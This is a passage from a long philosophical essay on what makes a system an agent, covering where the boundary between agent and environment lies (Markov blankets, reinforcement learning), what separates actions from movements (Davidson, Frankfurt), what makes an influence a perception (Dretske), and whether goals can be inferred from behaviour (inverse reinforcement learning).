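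Bohr did not think one could always put the line wherever one liked. According to *Bohr, QBism, and Beyond* (2019), Wolfgang Pauli was willing to treat measuring instruments in quantum physics as an extension of the observer's sense organs, but Bohr refused. He put the line between the observer and the apparatus, because our senses reach the apparatus directly and we can describe it to one another in ordinary words. A second line, between the apparatus and the atomic object, was also necessary. Bitbol and Osnaghi (2013) explain in *Bohr's Complementarity and Kant's Epistemology* that at least part of the instrument must stay outside the quantum description to serve as an instrument. Both lines are placed where they are so that people can obtain knowledge they can share.

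If purposes decide where the boundary goes, however, a definition of agency risks being circular. Whether the stick belongs to the person depends on what the person is doing with it, and "doing" is one of the words we wanted to explain. This causes no difficulty with people, because we already know that they are agents and can usually tell what they are trying to do, but it is less clear what to say about a spider and its web.

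A simpler response is that the person and the person with the stick are two different systems. Choosing a boundary then only selects which system to ask about, and the answer for each could be objective. Abel and colleagues grant that this view is natural, and they also rest their wider thesis, that agency is relative to a frame of reference, on other features of agency. Treating the two as separate systems also removes the need to choose a boundary in advance, since one could apply a definition to every possible grouping of variables and list those that qualify. Twenty variables allow over a million groupings, but the greater difficulty is that too many might qualify. If the person, the person with the stick and the person without one shoe all qualify, the definition still has to determine whether the room contains one agent or three.

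### What changes when the boundary moves

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to choose, and the theory starts from a division between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examines which quantities depend on where that division is made. For example, a program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The program runs the same way whether we count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment, but the value function, which gives the reward to expect from each situation, generally differs.

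Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and estimates 0.5 for both. If we count this limitation as part of the agent, the environment has two situations, with true values of 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong about both. If we count it as part of the environment, there is a single situation in which a fair coin decides the reward. Its true value is 0.5, so the learner is exactly right. Every event is the same under both descriptions, but a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second and only −0.5 under the first, although no reward in the example is negative.

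The best policy can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. In one of Jiang's constructions, which amounts to a coin game, a player's early moves set the probability, between one half and one, that a coin will land heads. The player then wins by correctly calling heads or tails. If the coin's face is among the inputs, the early moves don't matter, because an optimal player just calls what it sees. If it isn't, the best policy is to make heads as likely as possible and call heads. A learner that can't see the coin would therefore learn nothing useful from watching an optimal player that can. That learner may be playing perfectly if the boundary leaves the coin's face out of its inputs, but it is playing an easier game carelessly if the boundary includes it.

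One can push the boundary further by including in the environment's starting state all the random numbers it will ever use. Nothing after the start is then random, and "optimal" means optimal for an agent that knows every outcome in advance.

Moving the boundary does not change the average reward that a fixed policy earns from the usual starting situations, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. A definition of agency based on how much a system achieves can therefore give the same result wherever the boundary is drawn, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as achievement. But the boundary determines what information the system has, so a definition based on whether the system makes the best use of its information gives a result that depends on where the boundary is drawn.

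More data won't always settle which description is right. Jiang proves that no finite sample can in general reveal whether the functions a learner chooses among include the true value function. If there are so many situations that none comes up twice, nobody can tell a reward that depends on the situation from one that depends on a coin toss. Telling them apart would require returning to the same situation several times, and what counts as the same situation depends on the boundary between agent and environment.

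The boundary may also shift as a system learns. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, treat working out the state of the world as part of intelligent behaviour, and propose that the coupling between agent and environment should matter alongside reward. Both proposals concern systems that someone has already identified as agents.

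### Can statistics find the boundary?

An observer would be unnecessary if the boundary were already present in the way a system's variables depend on one another. The usual candidate is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes two other sets independent. For someone who knows the parents' genes, a grandmother's genes give no further information about the child's. If μ stands for the internal variables of a system, η for the external ones and b for the blanket, the condition is

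p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made blankets central to the *free energy principle*, which holds roughly that anything that lasts behaves as if drawing inferences about its surroundings. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, define a "thing" by its blanket and call the definition a stipulation. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states don't influence, and active states, which the external states don't influence. In their example of a bacterium, the inside of the cell is internal, its surface is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath the surface are active. The proposal looks well suited to the test that Barandiaran and colleagues set, since one could search unlabelled variables for blankets without knowing which of them are involved in perception.

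Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in this literature. The first requires that the inside and the outside not change each other directly. The second requires that the statistical condition above hold for the long-run distribution of the variables. They prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

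The thermostat shows how one can hold without the other. The weather affects the switch only through the room temperature, and the switch doesn't affect the weather, so the room temperature seems to separate them. Suppose the heater warms the room by 4 degrees an hour, and at 20 degrees the room loses 1 degree an hour on a mild day and 3 on a cold one. On the mild day the room rises past 20 at 3 degrees an hour and falls past it at 1, so it spends three times as long near 20 with the heater off as with it on. If we find the room at 20, the chance that the heater is on is therefore one in four. On the cold day it is three in four. So even when we know the room temperature exactly, we can learn more about the switch from the weather, and the statistical condition fails.

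Friston and colleagues accept that the two conditions are independent in general, but reply that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both. They also acknowledge that a statistical blanket could appear despite direct influences if those influences were fine-tuned, and they exclude such cases. The restriction makes the definition consistent but leaves open whether a given organism has a blanket.

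Biehl and colleagues also doubt that "sensory" and "active" are good names for two of the theory's four kinds of state. Under the assumptions of one version of the theory, the four kinds form a chain, in which sensory states influence the inside only through active states, and active states influence the outside only through sensory states. Friston and colleagues answer that the chain is a special case, perhaps common where only neighbouring parts interact, and that the general form allows sensory states to influence the inside directly.

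Biehl and colleagues do not reject the whole approach. Their objections don't affect models that assume an agent from the start, but a definition of agency can't make that assumption.

Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard physical models to argue that blankets are hard to obtain in systems away from equilibrium, which include all living things. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies to other critics, who held that some interesting systems have no blankets. It cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system's variables approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. These blankets are "soft", meaning that they may leak, and a "blanket index" measures how far each is from a perfect seal.

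If that result holds for real organisms, blankets would not be rare, as the complaint has it, but they would be less useful as boundaries. Because a large system would contain many of them, we would still not know whether the person ends at the hand or at the tip of the stick. We would also have to decide how much leakage to allow.

Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri (2022) raise a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and the world. Finding the first kind doesn't establish the second without philosophical premises that the mathematics can't supply. A model with one temperature for a whole room has different blankets from a model with a separate temperature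 for each wall and radiator, and the modeller chooses which to use. In lecture slides on the principle, Baltieri asks whether claims about what exists can rest on probabilities alone, and whether quantum systems would have to count as agents.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that blankets lie on a continuum from tools to real boundaries. That seems reasonable, since some models match the world's actual divisions better than others. A cell membrane would presumably lie near the real end, because it appears as a barrier in almost any model detailed enough to include it. But then the membrane is a good boundary because it remains one when we change the variables, and finding a blanket in a single model can't show that.

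## What makes a movement an action and an influence a perception?

Two people leave the top of a cliff 20 metres above the sea, one diving and the other slipping. The dive is an action and the fall is not, although both people hit the water after about two seconds at roughly 20 metres a second, and gravity and the air act on them in the same way for nearly all that time. Similarly, a hand may move towards a cup because its owner is reaching for it or because of a tremor, and a gull and a dead leaf may cross a bay on the same wind. Drawing the agent's boundary at the skin doesn't separate the reach from the tremor, because both are outputs of the body.

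Inputs raise the same problem. The sun warms a stone and the lizard lying on it, but only the lizard feels the heat.

### Reasons as causes

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson distinguished actions from other movements by their causes. He held that an intentional action has a "primary reason". *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) describes the reason's two parts as a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, towards actions with a certain property, and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property. If I flip a switch to light the room, I want to do something that lights the room, and I believe that flipping the switch will do so. The reason must also cause the action. Causes are events, but desires and beliefs are states that may last for years, so strictly the cause is the onset of one of them, such as my noticing the switch.

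The description matters because one event can be described in several ways. Suppose that by turning on the light I also alert a burglar I know nothing about. For Davidson this is a single event, which is intentional when described as turning on the light but not when described as alerting the burglar. It is my action under both descriptions because it is intentional under at least one. A tremor is not an action because it isn't intentional under any description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the resulting view the standard theory. On this view, something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way, and all other actions depend on intentional ones. The diver's desire to cool off and belief that diving would do it caused the dive. The person who slipped may have had the same desire and belief, but these didn't cause the slip.

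Davidson's account of a primary reason mentions both an agent and an action, which is fine in an account of reasons but would be circular in a definition of action. We could remove the circle by replacing "actions that light the room" with "movements of my body that light the room", and "the agent" with "whoever has the desire and the belief". This works because a being could have desires and beliefs without being able to act on them. But "desire" and "belief" are now undefined, and we can't say whether a bacterium acts until we know what having them requires. Davidson later held that it requires language, which would make the gull no more an agent than the leaf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of the theory can restrict it to intentional agency and allow that simpler kinds exist. Those simpler kinds would then need a separate account.

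### The climber who lets go

The theory also has trouble with some human movements. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They have caused the movement they favour, but the loosening isn't an action. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

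Some deviant chains go wrong later, after the agent has begun to act. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him for the inheritance accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew doesn't kill his uncle intentionally, but he does drive the car. The climber doesn't act at all, which makes that case harder for a theory of what action is.

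This is why the standard theory requires mental states to cause the movement "in the right way". If the right way is just the way they cause actions, the definition is circular. Several philosophers have therefore required that an intention guide and sustain the movement throughout, which would exclude the climber because the nervousness interrupts the guidance. The detailed version by Alfred Mele and Paul Moser (1994), which Di Nucci quotes in full, requires the person to follow a plan that is part of an intention. But following a plan is something that agents do, and the first condition in the analysis is that what the person does "is an action". Mele and Moser can assume this because they want to know which actions are intentional, but it means their analysis can't be used to define action.

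Davidson doubted that anyone would solve the problem, and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions. Alvin Goldman (1970) thought that finding the right way was a job for science. Chemistry offers an encouraging precedent. Chemists discovered what water is by analysing samples that everybody already called water, and could then use the result on liquids that nobody was sure about. Neuroscientists could likewise compare hands that people open on purpose with hands that open from fright, relying on our judgement only to choose the samples. But they would end up with a description of human nerves and muscles, and we would have to decide which features of that description matter before applying it to a bacterium.

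### Guidance

Di Nucci thinks deviant causal chains seem deviant because the person has lost control. Di Nucci grants that this doesn't refute causal theories, since one might explain control in causal terms, but prefers to start from control itself. Harry Frankfurt did so in *The Problem of Action* (1978), where he argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever started it.

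Frankfurt first explains what makes a movement purposive. Something must be ready to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with the movement's course, and whatever compensates must be independent of what caused the disturbance. If a gust pushes a car to the left and the driver steers to the right, the gust explains why the car was off course but not the correction. The corrections need not happen. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never intervene, but he still guides the car because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so.

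A sleeping driver might have left the same record but would have a different policy, because they wouldn't respond to a gust. Guidance also gives the right result for the climber, provided that the unnerved climber could not have tightened the grip again.

Another advantage is that guidance doesn't require reasons. Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. This is the same contrast as between my raising my arm and somebody else lifting it, so it can't depend on abilities that only people have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, the movements of the walking spider's legs have a purpose "for the spider".

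But not all purposive movements are actions. Carter recounts Frankfurt's example of the pupil of the eye, which widens when the light fades. The movement is purposive, since further changes in the light would bring further adjustments, but it is guided by a mechanism inside the person rather than by the person. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes movements that the agent guides from movements controlled by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent. To apply this distinction, we need to know which mechanisms we can identify with the agent, and the account doesn't specify this. We have a fairly good idea for people, partly because they can tell us what they were trying to do, but it is less clear for the spider. If small nerve circuits near the legs coordinated the steps, we could say either that the spider guides its legs or that the circuits guide them.

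Di Nucci points out another circularity that such an account has to avoid. If controlling a movement is something we do, then explaining action by control already assumes the idea of doing something. Frankfurt's coasting driver shows how to avoid this, because being ready to intervene is not itself an activity. Di Nucci suggests treating it as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. This takes "doing" out of the definition, but it makes the test for guidance rather easy to meet. In a car with two sets of pedals, a driving instructor may be ready to brake for the whole lesson without ever doing so. By Frankfurt's test the instructor guides the car just as the coasting driver did, even though the learner is driving.

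### The disappearing agent

Some philosophers think that theories like Davidson's leave out the agent. They argue that if an action is only a movement with certain mental events among its causes, then events cause other events but nobody does anything. This is the "disappearing agent" objection. E. J. Lowe regards deviant causal chains as merely a symptom of this problem.

David Velleman (1992) gives the objection a narrower form. People can disown a desire even while it moves them, so a desire can cause a movement without the person taking part. Velleman looks for a mental attitude that could play the agent's role because nobody can disown it, and proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Mele replies that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts. Someone who acts half-heartedly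 still takes part, so he prefers to speak of a "shrinking" agent.

This is a good answer when we already know which human being to point to. But it can't help us define an agent, because "the human being who acts" takes acting for granted. The rival theories have the same limitation, because they treat the agent, or an act, as a basic term. Some philosophers hold that the agent, as a lasting thing, causes the action in a way that we can't reduce to causation by events. Others trace actions back to uncaused acts of will. Critics also object that neither theory explains what an agent's control consists in.

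A definition of agency that doesn't presuppose agents has to describe processes none of which is an agent, just as "H₂O" describes water without using the word "water". So it is no objection that the description contains only events. It might still describe the wrong events, and the climber example shows that "a fitting desire and belief caused the movement" isn't yet the right description.

### Energy, influence and modulation

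Barandiaran and colleagues look for the difference in the interaction itself, without mentioning desires or beliefs. Any physical interaction affects both sides, since the wind pushes the gull and the gull pushes the air, but an agent is supposed to be a source of activity in a way its surroundings are not. They call this *interactional asymmetry* and try to explain it first by energy, then by statistical influence, and finally by what they call modulation.

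The energy proposal includes Kauffman's work cycles and a related view by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno (2000), on which a system channels flows of energy to sustain processes that it then uses again. A cell does this by linking reactions that release energy to reactions that need it. The criterion works well in many cases. A cell spends its own energy when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when it bursts because water has seeped in. Similarly, a bacterium spends energy to swim but not to drift with the currents in a pond.

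By this criterion, a gliding bird's flight is passive, because the wind supplies most of the energy. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had accepted that conclusion, but Barandiaran and colleagues reject the criterion instead, since birds exploit the wind to get where they are going. A defender of the criterion could count only the bird's slight wing movements as its action, since its own metabolism powers them. But we also want to say that the bird flew to the cliff, and that its wing movements were the cause. Comparing amounts of energy can't justify this, because almost all the energy came from the wind.

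An observer can measure influence statistically by recording many variables over time and testing whether changes inside the system precede and help predict changes outside it. If they do so more than the reverse, the system counts as the source. This test does not depend on energy, so a slight tilt of a wing could count for more than a strong wind. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the usual measures rely on assumptions, such as that the statistical pattern stays the same over time, and that they would miss the dive. A dive and a fall produce almost the same data except for a split second at the edge, and gravity and the air dominate both. A large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference, but nobody has one.

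Prediction can also mislead when there is plenty of data. A barometer's needle moves hours before a storm and helps to predict it, but doesn't cause it. An analyst who also measured the air pressure would notice this, but would first have to suspect that the pressure mattered.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore give up on finding the main cause and settle for something weaker. An agent sometimes changes the *conditions* under which it and its environment affect each other, and the environment typically doesn't. They write this as three equations:

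dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, the rate at which each changes depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions that shape this mutual influence, including conditions inside the system, and p stands for some of them. In the third equation, the system's own state changes p during a limited period T. The relation is asymmetric because there is no matching equation in which E changes p.

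Let v be the diver's downward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, and let p be 1 while the rock supports the diver's weight and 0 afterwards. Ignoring air resistance, v changes at the rate g(1 − p). While p is 1, the diver's speed stays at zero. Then a sequence of muscle movements carries the diver over the edge, p becomes 0, and the diver accelerates at g. The diver supplies hardly any of the energy and has hardly any influence on the next two seconds, but the diver changed p. If the edge had crumbled instead, the rock would have changed p. The same muscle movements in the middle of a field would have produced only a hop, so whether they amount to a dive depends on the rest of Q, much of which the diver can't alter. The gull also fits this pattern because it sets the angle at which its wings meet the wind, whereas the wind sets the leaf's angle.

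Modulation doesn't distinguish every dive from every fall. Someone who trips over their own feet at the edge has also changed p by moving their muscles, and a tremor may alter a person's grip on a cup. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this. They say that in a proper action the change is "somehow aimed at a particular outcome", and they cover that aim with a separate requirement, that of a norm.

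It is also hard to say which quantities belong in p. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be turned into ordinary variables in a way that makes the equations symmetrical again. But a larger model could include the diver's position and calculate the rock's support from it, and it would need no third equation. In their conclusion, they concede that what counts as modulating a parameter, or as one variable influencing another, is often "a matter of choice for the modeler".

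In the model of the thermostat and its room, s shows whether the heater is on, and whether the thermostat modulates depends on how we treat s. If we treat s as a condition on the exchange of heat between the room and the outdoors, and the thermostat resets that condition from time to time, then the thermostat modulates the exchange. If we treat s as a second variable alongside the room temperature, the thermostat and the room simply influence each other. The equations are the same in both cases, so modulation fails the test of unlabelled variables that Barandiaran and colleagues set for an ideal definition. They suggest comparing the complexity of the mechanism that produces the behaviour with that of the interaction, but think it more likely that progress will require linking asymmetry to norms.

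The pupil is a problem for them too. They say an agent must act as a whole, without an inner module driving it, but they leave open how to classify a reflex, which may serve the organism well while running independently of the rest of it.

### Sensing heat and being heated

The stone's temperature closely follows the sun's heat, so it carries information about the heat, as does the state of the lizard's nerves. If perceiving only required an internal state that correlates with something outside, the stone would perceive. Requiring the state to have effects as well would still wrongly count the stone as a perceiver, because the stone expands as it warms and may crack the mortar beside it.

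Fred Dretske's theory adds a condition on *why* the internal state has its effects. The theory is part of an answer to a puzzle that opens Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993). If nerves fully explain why my arm rose to turn on the computer, it is unclear what is left for my reasons to explain. A meaningful state can cause something without its meaning playing a role. In an example from Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a soprano's singing shatters a glass. The words mean something, but the pitch and loudness break the glass, and nonsense syllables would have broken it too.

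Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions that Dretske proposed in the book and in later papers, including one from 1999. For an output to be an action, the system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of the environment. It must also learn to produce the output when it is in that state, partly *because* of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some and finds them tasty, and a connection forms so that the state now triggers pecking. It triggers pecking and not, say, flight because it correlated with red pellets. The state has become an indicator of red pellets, and what it indicates helps to explain what the bird does.

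This distinguishes the lizard from the stone. If a lizard learns to leave a rock that gets too hot, an internal state controls the leaving because that state correlates with heat. The stone's temperature also has effects, but being a sign of heat is not why it has them.

A thermostat's temperature sensor controls the heater because it responds to temperature, but an engineer made the connection. Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some internal state of the plant must correlate with the season, and evolution connected that state to the change of colour. Dretske counts neither the thermostat nor the plant as an agent, because neither learned. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. One could answer that without this requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents.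 Butlin finds that unsatisfying as a justification, but suggests that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their original form. The learning requirement also implies that a spider's walking, which Frankfurt chose as a clear case of action, is not an action if the spider was born knowing how to walk, and that a bacterium's swimming isn't one either.

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are also too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, for instance, and training connected these patterns to the label "panda" because of that correlation, so AlexNet acts by Dretske's conditions. Butlin replies that it performs a function without pursuing a goal, much as a heart does, and that an agent must also learn which outputs lead to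 good results later on. A program that learns a video game from its score may learn to make a move that scores nothing now but makes high scores possible later. AlexNet can't learn this way, because the label it gives to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

### The pilot who has never seen a reef

Dretske's conditions refer to "a feature of the environment", but an internal state usually correlates with several features. The bird's visual state correlates with red pellets, tasty pellets and red light falling on the eye. We might say that the bird sees pellets, but that may only be how we would describe the scene.

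Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this point with a story that Rohde and Stewart retell in *Ascriptional and ‘genuine’ autonomy*. A pilot who has spent his whole life inside a submarine watches meters and pulls levers so well that the submarine passes safely through a reef. Someone on the shore admires how he avoided the obstacles, but the pilot doesn't know what an obstacle, a reef or a submarine is. He knows only that certain levers keep certain readings where they should be. Maturana and Varela conclude that a biologist's description of what an animal perceives belongs to the biologist's point of view, and that organisms create their own objects and meanings according to their needs and history.

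The submarine story is a warning against assuming that an organism perceives whatever we see in front of it. It is less useful for distinguishing sensing from being affected, because it starts with a pilot who can already read a meter. The salt water affects the hull, and the story doesn't explain why the pilot perceives and the hull does not.

A bacterium is a better example because it has no pilot inside. Barandiaran and colleagues describe *E. coli* swimming up a gradient of an attractive substance. An observer sees the bacterium move through space towards a source, but the mechanism that controls its tail-like flagella receives only a single intensity, which rises and falls over time and varies with how the flagella turn. The mechanism tends to make this intensity rise. It registers no distances or directions, and the bacterium's movement through space is irrelevant to the bacterium itself.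 If an experimenter raised the concentration everywhere in the dish at once, the bacterium would keep swimming straight ahead as though it were approaching a source.

So "it senses the sugar over there" overstates what the mechanism can register, and "it senses that the intensity is rising" is closer. But the word "senses" still needs explaining. Feedback doesn't explain it, because a room is in a feedback loop with its thermostat, and we don't usually say that the room senses the thermostat.

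### Where function and goal come in

For an influence to count as a perception, the state it produces seems to need a function. If someone holds a lit match under a thermostat in a cold room, the heater stays off, and we say that the thermostat has misread the room's temperature. Nothing has gone wrong physically, because the sensor is hot and responds as hot sensors do. The reading is mistaken only because the sensor's function is to track the temperature of the room. A stone beside a fire also gets hot, but its temperature can't be a mistaken reading because the stone has no such function.

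Accounts of action need something similar. According to *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019), philosophers who think that reasons are causes and those who deny it share the same model case, which is someone moving to achieve something, such as going to the fridge to get a drink. Twitches and the body's automatic responses don't count as actions. Frankfurt's account replaces desires with corrections, but a correction has to restore the course the movement was supposed to take. A ball rolling downhill also changes course when it hits a stone, but the stone interferes with the ball only if the ball was supposed to go somewhere. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) similarly connects agency to control within a hierarchical structure, and bases this view on a theory of goal-directed systems.

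Dretske's conditions depend on goals, although they mention only states, correlations, outputs and learning. The bird's visual state became connected to pecking because the pellets were a reward. Had they made the bird ill, it would have learned to avoid them. A path that walkers wear across a field also changes with use, in a way that makes further use more likely, but the field has not learned. To say that the bird has, we have to count some outcomes as better for it. Barandiaran and colleagues hope to find such a standard in what a system needs in order to keep itself going, and some mathematical definitions of action and perception avoid goals altogether. For everyone else, it matters a great deal whether we can tell if a system has goals, and what they are, without first deciding that it is an agent.

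## Can a goal be read off from behaviour?

Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that outputs the setting "20 degrees" whatever happens in the room. We could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees and that it always succeeds. Their other example is a rock rolling down a hill. Its goal might be to roll down the hill or to convince all observers that it is a rock, and it succeeds equally at both. Most people would say that neither thing has a goal. Yet their behaviour fits these goals perfectly, which is often a much better fit than between a dieter's behaviour and the goal of losing weight.

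Whatever the rock does, we can adjust the goal to fit. If it rolls into a hollow halfway down and stays there, it was not doing everything possible to reach the valley, but its behaviour still fits the goal of moving downhill whenever the ground beneath it slopes. Machine learning researchers have worked out how far such adjustments can go, because they want to infer people's goals from what people do.

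### Rewards that fit every policy

In reinforcement learning, a goal takes the form of a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger total reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell suggest that a machine could use this to learn a skill from an expert. They also suggest that a scientist could use it to find out what reward "a natural system" is maximising, which is close to what a biologist would like to know about a bacterium.

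The main difficulty for Ng and Russell is that many reward functions fit any given policy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy earns the same amount and all of them are optimal. This reward fits the thermostat, the rock and a chess champion equally well. A definition that only requires a system to be optimal for some reward doesn't exclude such solutions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* fairly calls "just silly".

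We could require the observed policy to be strictly better than its rivals. Ng and Russell similarly propose choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the others. This eliminates the zero reward. However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that we could give a positive reward to whatever action the system takes in each situation and zero to all other actions. The observed policy is then the only optimal one, and the "goal" is to do exactly what the system does.

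Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change what the agent prefers. But Cao and colleagues show that behaviour leaves more than this undetermined. They consider agents that choose better actions more often, though not always. If there are n situations and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1. With ten situations and two actions, we would have to work out twenty rewards from ten probabilities.

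We don't know how much the agent values being in each situation, given everything that may follow from it. An action can be attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to, and the policy reflects only the two combined. For example, someone who walks to work through the park may enjoy the park, or may want to pass the bakery at the far end.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption made so far that the agent is good at getting what it wants. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any R and any π, there is some planner that turns R into π, so any reward function can be part of a pair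 that fits the observed policy.

Suppose that Anna has salad for lunch every day, although the canteen also serves soup. Armstrong and Mindermann's general recipe gives three odd explanations of her policy:

| Reward | Planner | What this means for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | produces this policy whatever the reward | She wants nothing and would have salad anyway |
| 1 for salad, 0 for soup | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to choose salad, and does |
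| −1 for salad, 0 for soup | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wants to avoid salad, and gets it wrong every day |

The true explanation is presumably more complicated. Perhaps she prefers soup but wants to be healthy, and overestimates how healthy the salad is. We might hope to find such an explanation by looking at enough of her behaviour and choosing the simplest account of it.

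Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for each pair in the table needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so these pairs are about as simple as any that fit.

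A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's planner would have to include such details. Still, it is only a conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, though a plausible one.

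They do prove a related and perhaps more worrying result. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Anna wants to be healthy or wants to be ill and goes about it in exactly the wrong way.

The proof depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Anna's lunches is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. This seems reasonable, because whoever designed such a language would already have to know the correct explanation.

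Yet people constantly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these from observation alone. These assumptions may work well for Anna, because we are much like her, but it is far from clear which ones we should make about a bacterium.

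The first row of the table also matters for the definition of agency. Its planner ignores the reward, so it isn't planning anything. It does the same thing whatever the goal is. We would say the same about the rock, yet this is among the simplest explanations of what a person does.

### A success signal that the system cannot see

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the agent's environment as known. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what we could conclude from a system's behaviour alone, without that knowledge. Their work belongs to a programme, inspired by Dennett, on *as-if agents*, which are systems whose behaviour matches what a rational agent with some beliefs and goals would do. The programme takes no position on whether such systems really have those beliefs and goals. A thermostat may lack something that true agents have, but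 it would still be useful to know in what sense it behaves like an agent.

The framework has two main parts. The first is the system's policy, which McGregor and colleagues describe one step at a time. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output. The actual output and the input that arrives with it then determine a new policy for the remaining steps. So an output can depend on earlier inputs but never on later ones.

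The second part, an *environment*, is the same kind of object facing the other way, which receives the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. It also gives out a further signal at each step, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success, which the system does not receive. The goal is for ⊤ to occur at least once. If S(π, ε) is the probability that this happens when policy π meets environment ε, then π is *optimal* for ε when

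S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

In that case, McGregor and colleagues think we may attribute to the system the goal and beliefs that ε represents. Under this interpretation, the environment ε represents the surroundings the system believes it is in, which may be nothing like its real surroundings. For example, a thermostat in a shop window might in this sense believe that it is heating a house.

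Because the signal is hidden, an agent may do best to act as if it believed something improbable. Suppose you throw balls at targets in the dark and need only one hit. Your first throw has a 90% chance of hitting. The next target will be on the left if you hit and on the right if you miss, but you can't tell which happened. Your best choice is to throw the second ball to the right, even though the target is probably on the left, because the second throw matters only if the first missed.

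McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, the new policy after any step is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but also assumes that no success has occurred yet. After the first throw, you would be treated as certain that the target is on the right.

They also show how to avoid this oddity by rewriting the original environment so that success can happen only once. The attributed beliefs then change by the ordinary rule, and you are 90% sure that the target is on the left, but you know that hitting it is no longer useful. Both accounts lead to the same throw. So even when we can say exactly how a system's "beliefs" change, we can't work out from its behaviour what they are.

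### An environment for every policy

It is easy to find an environment for which a given system is optimal. If the environment gives out ⊤ at every step, no matter what the system does, then every policy succeeds with certainty and is therefore optimal, even one that chooses at random. An environment that never gives out ⊤ also works, because every policy then has zero probability of success, so none is better than another. So every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though the ones given by these environments are as trivial as the zero reward.

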